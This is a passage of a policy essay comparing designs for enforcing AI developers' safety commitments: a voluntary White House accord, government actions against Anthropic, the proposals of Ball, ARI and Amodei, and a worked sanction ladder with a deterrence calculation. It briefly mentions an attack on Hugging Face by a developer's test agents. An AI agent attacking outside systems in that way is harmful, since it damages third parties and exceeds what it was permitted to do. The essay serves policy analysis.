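| A meeting at which independent directors check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

These dates are useful because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, but a company that misses a deadline faces no stated consequence. The last commitment is even weaker because The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

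Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the models because they are so complex. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

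Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments than complexity. The companies signed the accord about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while the EU took more than five years from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Voluntary commitments can also become law. Developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, and SB 53 made the promises in such frameworks enforceable.

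Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was about half the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

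Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had disclosed. A company could protect its model weights well and sensibly say little about how, so the low security scores are weak evidence of bad security and better evidence that the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their word. Under the new accord, an auditor could give the public that information, but only if it publishes its findings.

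Companies that sign the accord can still face penalties for what they do afterward. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers by the end of September, and American consumer law forbids deceptive claims. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might therefore break the law, but the offense would be misleading customers, not breaking the accord.

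### Anthropic's withdrawn models

The government has also imposed a severe measure without having stated any milder ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and Congress did not write them to penalize safety lapses. An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

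A 19-day withdrawal can cost a developer far more than any fine in California or New York. If a developer earned $30 million a day from the withdrawn models, it would lose $570 million in sales, before counting customers who switched permanently to a rival. The measure is also quick and easy to reverse, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers, so it suits emergencies when waiting for a court could be disastrous.

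A penalty deters breaches only if companies know what counts as a breach. The accord lists duties but does not say what happens to a company that neglects them. The June measure imposed a heavy burden, but officials published no list of duties with it, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have to guess what they objected to. Officials do seem to have a milder option, since OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it is informal and other developers cannot see when it applies. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

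Courts offer little protection here because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies. Even a successful challenge would probably have come too late, since Anthropic's models were available again in less than three weeks.

The government could keep this power for emergencies and still make it more predictable. For example, it could publish in advance which test results would lead to a withdrawal, give its reasons within a few days, and set a date when the order would lapse unless an official renewed it.

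### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Vague powers also make it easier to punish a company for something other than safety. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of work done by the Pentagon and defence contractors.

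The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

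The Pentagon reasonably argues that a military relying on a model needs to know that the supplier will not change or restrict it during an operation, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Yet any developer that updates its own models has a similar ability. If that ability is enough for a designation, officials can choose which company to designate, and they may choose one that has annoyed them.

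This matters for safety because an arbitrary penalty weakens deterrence in the same way as a false alarm. Suppose a developer expects a 20 percent chance of a ruinous sanction if it skips a safety test, and the same chance if it runs every test but argues with the government. Even a very large sanction then gives the developer no reason to run the tests. But the developer has a good reason to avoid arguing with the government, including about whether a use of its models is safe.

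The June withdrawal and the designation affected the same company in the same year, which invites suspicion but does not show that the Commerce Department acted because of the Pentagon's dispute. Published reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether it did. It would be harder to disguise a quarrel as a safety measure if enforcers had to name the safety duty a developer broke, and if officials negotiating a contract with the developer could not decide the case.

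## Three enforcement designs compared on two safety lapses

Officials would find it harder to punish a company arbitrarily if the law set out in advance who checks developers, who judges them and what happens after a breach. Three recent proposals for American law would settle these questions differently. None had passed by early December 2026.

### The three proposals

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license private verifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that earned a certificate would have a safe harbour, which would bar tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) against them when a customer misused their models. A developer would lose the safe harbour if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent,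 and its verifier could also revoke the safe harbour if the developer failed to meet the standards. The safe harbour would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still sue over an attack by a developer's test agents.

Ball wants several verifiers to compete, which could tempt developers to pick the most lenient one. The commission could therefore withdraw the licence of a verifier that ignored breaches, and every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour at once.

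Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government the central role. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and no revision could lower the level of public safety. Examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

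At first, government staff would conduct all examinations. If enough capable private verifiers emerged, they could take over much of the work of checking whether developers followed their frameworks, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks were adequate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

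*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require every frontier developer to give independent evaluators inside the company roughly the same access as an employee. This would include Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Government agencies, or groups they license, would also test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

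| | Ball | ARI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that choose to | All developers above the thresholds | All frontier developers |
| Who checks | A private verifier, once a year | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Evaluators inside the company and outside testers |
| Main sanction | Loss of the safe harbour | Penalties set by Congress, and emergency orders to halt or recall a model | An order blocking release, training or internal use |
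| Protection from lawsuits | Yes, over customers' misuse | None | None |

ARI's and Amodei's proposals both fit the government-enforced standards in the study by Mitch and colleagues, who rate that approach high for security and likely compliance but say it burdens industry the most. Ball's proposal is closest to their scheme for authorising AI developers to sell to the federal government, which they rate medium for security, compliance and burden. Under both Ball's proposal and that scheme, developers join voluntarily to get a benefit they can later lose. The ratings are judgements about protecting models from theft, so they may not hold for other safety duties.

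The case studies behind the ratings are firmer evidence against letting companies assess their own compliance. In the early years of a federal medical privacy law, the US health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon found similar problems among contractors that had attested to their own cybersecurity. None of the three proposals relies mainly on self-assessment.

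### A simulated regulator

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* with six AI developers, a regulator, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasted 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models played the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and these actors all followed fixed rules in others.

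The regulator's enforcement ladder had five steps: seek voluntary commitments, publish a warning, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a sanction. In the runs with fixed rules, each step had a waiting time, from three rounds for a voluntary commitment to ten for a sanction. The regulator could open an emergency investigation immediately after a critical incident. An audit cut the developer's research efficiency by 15 percent for three rounds.

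In one run with language models, the leading developer had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round. The regulator commissioned an audit five rounds later. By the end of the run, the developer's share had recovered only to about 68 percent. Customers punished the developer sooner than the regulator did, and probably more severely.

This is only one run, and the simulated customers react to incidents by rules that Dave and colleagues wrote. In the runs with fixed rules, a developer moves money into safety whenever the regulator targets that developer. Because this response is built in, those runs cannot test whether intervention works. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and leave the question of how well audits enforce safety commitments to future work.

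In the main experiment, keeping test details private narrowed the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. If the same holds for real tests, a regulator cannot assume that a secret test is always more accurate than a public one.

The simulated regulator sees only public scores, incidents and news coverage. It would probably learn of a concealed test result only after the model had caused harm. The three proposals would give real regulators better sources, and two invented lapses show how much difference that might make. The times below are estimates unless a proposal sets them.

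### A safety report three weeks late

Suppose a developer must publish a safety report by 1 March but publishes it on 22 March because the team writing it was short-staffed. The report is accurate, and no model has become more dangerous.

Under Ball's proposal, the verifier might notice the late report the next day if it tracked deadlines, or not until the yearly audit. The verifier would choose the response. Revoking the safe harbour would be far too harsh, so a sensible verifier would agree a correction plan instead. Mitch and colleagues found that several American security regimes use such plans, and that organisations must carry them out to stay in good standing. Here, the developer would complete the plan by publishing the report. A developer that was late every year might face nothing worse, because a strict verifier could lose it as a client.

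Under ARI's blueprint, anyone, including the regulator, could see that the report was missing. The regulator would decide on a penalty, but ARI leaves the amount to Congress. A fixed charge could follow within weeks, while a fine that required a hearing might take months. The developer would have fixed the problem by publishing the report, but ARI sets no date after which an old breach stops counting. Unless Congress added one, a single late report could count against a developer until the law expired.

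The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside the company would probably know in February that the report was behind schedule and could warn managers before the deadline passed. If the report was still late, a government agency would have to respond. Stanton's account of the proposal mentions no fines, and blocking a model over a late document would usually be excessive.

However, Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts to train a new frontier model. If the late report was that assessment, the law could bar training from starting without it. The developer would lose three weeks and regain good standing on the day the report appeared, and no official would have to choose a penalty.

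### A concealed test result

Now suppose that a month before release, the developer's own test shows that its new model gives usable help with a biological weapon. A manager deletes the result and reports that the model passed, and three other employees know about it.

| | Ball | ARI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice | The verifier at its next audit, or an employee | Government testers, examiners or a whistleblower | Evaluators inside the company, outside testers or an employee |
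| Who decides | The verifier, or a court if a victim sues | The regulator, and a court if a halt lasts beyond 72 hours | The government, under a set procedure |
| What follows | Loss of the safe harbour | A halt or recall, and any fine that Congress allows | A block on the release |
| How long it takes | Up to a year or more | Hours for a halt, months or years for a fine | Days or weeks |
| Way back to good standing | A new certificate | New safeguards that satisfy the regulator | A clean test by outsiders |

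With one audit a year, the verifier in Ball's proposal would arrive an average of six months after the concealment, when customers would already have been using the model for five months. It might find nothing, because the manager had deleted the result. A verifier that had already certified the developer would also have a reason to keep quiet, since the commission might ask how it had missed the problem.

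The penalty also depends on luck, because losing the safe harbour costs a developer money only if a customer misuses the model and the victims sue. A developer whose dangerous model happened to cause no harm might lose very little. Ball's outline sets no waiting period before a developer can seek a new certificate, and the developer could try a different verifier.

Under ARI's blueprint, government testers could test the model for the same ability, so they would not need the deleted result. If they found the ability, or if an employee told them about it, senior officials could order the developer to stop at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present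 or imminent severe harm.

ARI would also penalise knowingly false statements in reports on how far a developer has automated its research. Congress should extend this rule to test results.

Evaluators inside the company are most likely to discover the concealment before release, when blocking the model does the most good. They might see the test under way or hear about it from one of the three employees. But the manager would know they were there and could keep them out of meetings or run the test on a system they could not see.

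Blocking the release is also a poor penalty for concealment, because the government would have blocked the model anyway if the developer had reported the result honestly. A manager who hides the result risks nothing extra unless the law punishes the concealment separately. The same is true of an emergency halt under ARI's blueprint.

### One full ladder

A single ladder of sanctions could combine the useful parts of all three proposals and add the missing penalties. The example below is for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. A panel that took no part in the investigation hears appeals at steps 2 to 4.

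| Step | Lapses that start here | Response | Automatic or discretionary | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | A first late or incomplete document | A public notice | Automatic | 14 days to file | Regulator corrects errors within 5 days |
| 2. Daily charge | A second late document within a year, or one still missing after step 1 | $100,000 a day | Automatic | 60 days, then step 3 | Panel rules within 30 days and can order a refund |
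| 3. Correction plan | A skipped test or security review | No release until the developer completes the step, and a fine of up to $100 million | Delay automatic, fine discretionary | 60 days to decide the fine | Panel rules within 30 days while the delay continues |
| 4. Growth limit | Concealment, or refusing to admit inspectors | No training or release of more capable models, and a fine of up to $300 million | First 90 days automatic after a finding, the rest discretionary | 90 days, then month by month | Panel rules within 14 days while the limit continues |
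| 5. Withdrawal | A dangerous release | The developer withdraws the model and secures the weights | Discretionary | 72 hours unless a court extends it | Court rules within 14 days |
| 6. Shutdown | A second concealment, or defying an order at step 4 or 5 | The developer stops all frontier work and another company runs its existing services | Discretionary, with a court's approval | Court review every six months | Higher court |

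The late report would bring a notice and then seven days of charges totaling $700,000. That is probably more than the cost of finishing the report on time, and nobody would have to argue about the developer's motives.

A developer that concealed the result would start at step 4, even if it had a perfect record. If the model was already in use, officials would also order its withdrawal under step 5. A developer that confessed before release and before anyone else reported the concealment would start at step 3 instead, so it would still have a reason to confess.

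The growth limit would start automatically, but only after the enforcer had heard the developer's side and made a finding of concealment.

Amodei's fifth principle and the proposed speed limit suggest a milder form of growth limit. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The standard wait would apply to every developer, so it is not a penalty in itself, but a longer wait for one developer while its rivals carried on could be a serious penalty.

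Each breach should also eventually stop counting against the developer. A late report could drop off the record after one year, and a skipped test after two years and a clean examination. Concealment could stay on the record for at least three years, until the developer has also passed two clean examinations by different teams. A successful appeal would erase the finding immediately.

### Whether the ladder would deter concealment

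Suppose the developer gains $250 million by concealing the result and releasing on time. It has a 30 percent chance of being caught. If caught, it pays a $300 million fine and faces a 90-day growth limit, which costs it $10 million a day, or $900 million in total. It values later losses at 90 percent of their full amount. Under the earlier deterrence condition, concealment costs it an average of 0.3 × ($300 million + 0.9 × $900 million), or $333 million. This is more than the $250 million gain, so the ladder deters concealment.

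The next table changes one assumption at a time to find the point where concealment starts to pay.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Concealment pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 30% | Below 22.5% |
| Gain from concealment | $250 million | Above $333 million |
| Cost of the growth limit | $900 million | Below $593 million |
| Chance that the enforcer imposes the limit | 100% | Below 66% |
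| Discount factor | 0.9 | Below 0.59 |
| Fine | $300 million | Below $23 million |

The result depends most on the probability of detection. Concealment becomes profitable if that probability falls by a quarter, while the fine could fall by more than 90 percent before the same happened. Lawmakers who want to deter concealment should therefore focus more on the chance of detection than on the maximum fine.

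Nobody has measured how likely a concealed AI test result is to be detected. If a yearly audit had a 10 percent chance of detecting one, concealment would cost the developer an average of $111 million, less than half of what it gains. If outside testers had a 50 percent chance, evaluators inside the company 30 percent and employees 20 percent, and the three were independent, the combined chance would be 72 percent and the average cost about $800 million. If all three relied on records that the manager controlled, the chance could fall back towards 10 percent.

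A developer that supplies the armed forces might think there is only a 50% chance that officials would impose the growth limit, in which case it would be better off hiding a lapse.

### Capture, delay and state power

Critics of Ball's proposal can argue that a verifier competing for clients would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom plants in Gujarat chose and paid. Ball replies that developers would avoid a lax verifier, because if one client caused a disaster, all the others could lose their safe harbour. He also suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry.

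Limits on shares and staff would help, but the threat to withdraw a verifier's licence may not be credible. If two verifiers each served three developers, withdrawing one licence would strip three companies of protection, including two that might have done nothing wrong. Ball acknowledges that withdrawal is a blunt instrument.

The safe harbour is also disputed, because Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability as it is. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. These are reasonable arguments against liability for misuse that a developer could not have prevented. The exception for deceit matters because they are much less persuasive when the developer knew of the danger and hid it.

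ARI's blueprint could be too slow. Officials would have to write standards, hire examiners and revise the rules while developers released new models every few months. ARI replies that the government could start examining developers without waiting for a market in private verifiers, and that emergency orders would take effect immediately. Developers would also have to report any major change in the automation of their research within four business days. These measures would speed up warnings and emergency action, but ordinary penalties could still take years.

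Congress may be even slower. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation of AI. A veto would also delay Amodei's proposal, which has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Part of the distrust concerns Amodei's own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier version of the plan on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf added in a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this by letting the government block models.

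But an agency that can stop a training run can also decide which companies keep competing, and it could use a safety review to punish a critic or help a favourite. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing AI risks is still too weak. He still supports the power because he thinks companies are even less likely to weigh the risks in the public's interest. Independent judges could overturn a decision officials made out of spite, but they would struggle to tell when officials had honestly misjudged a model's risks.
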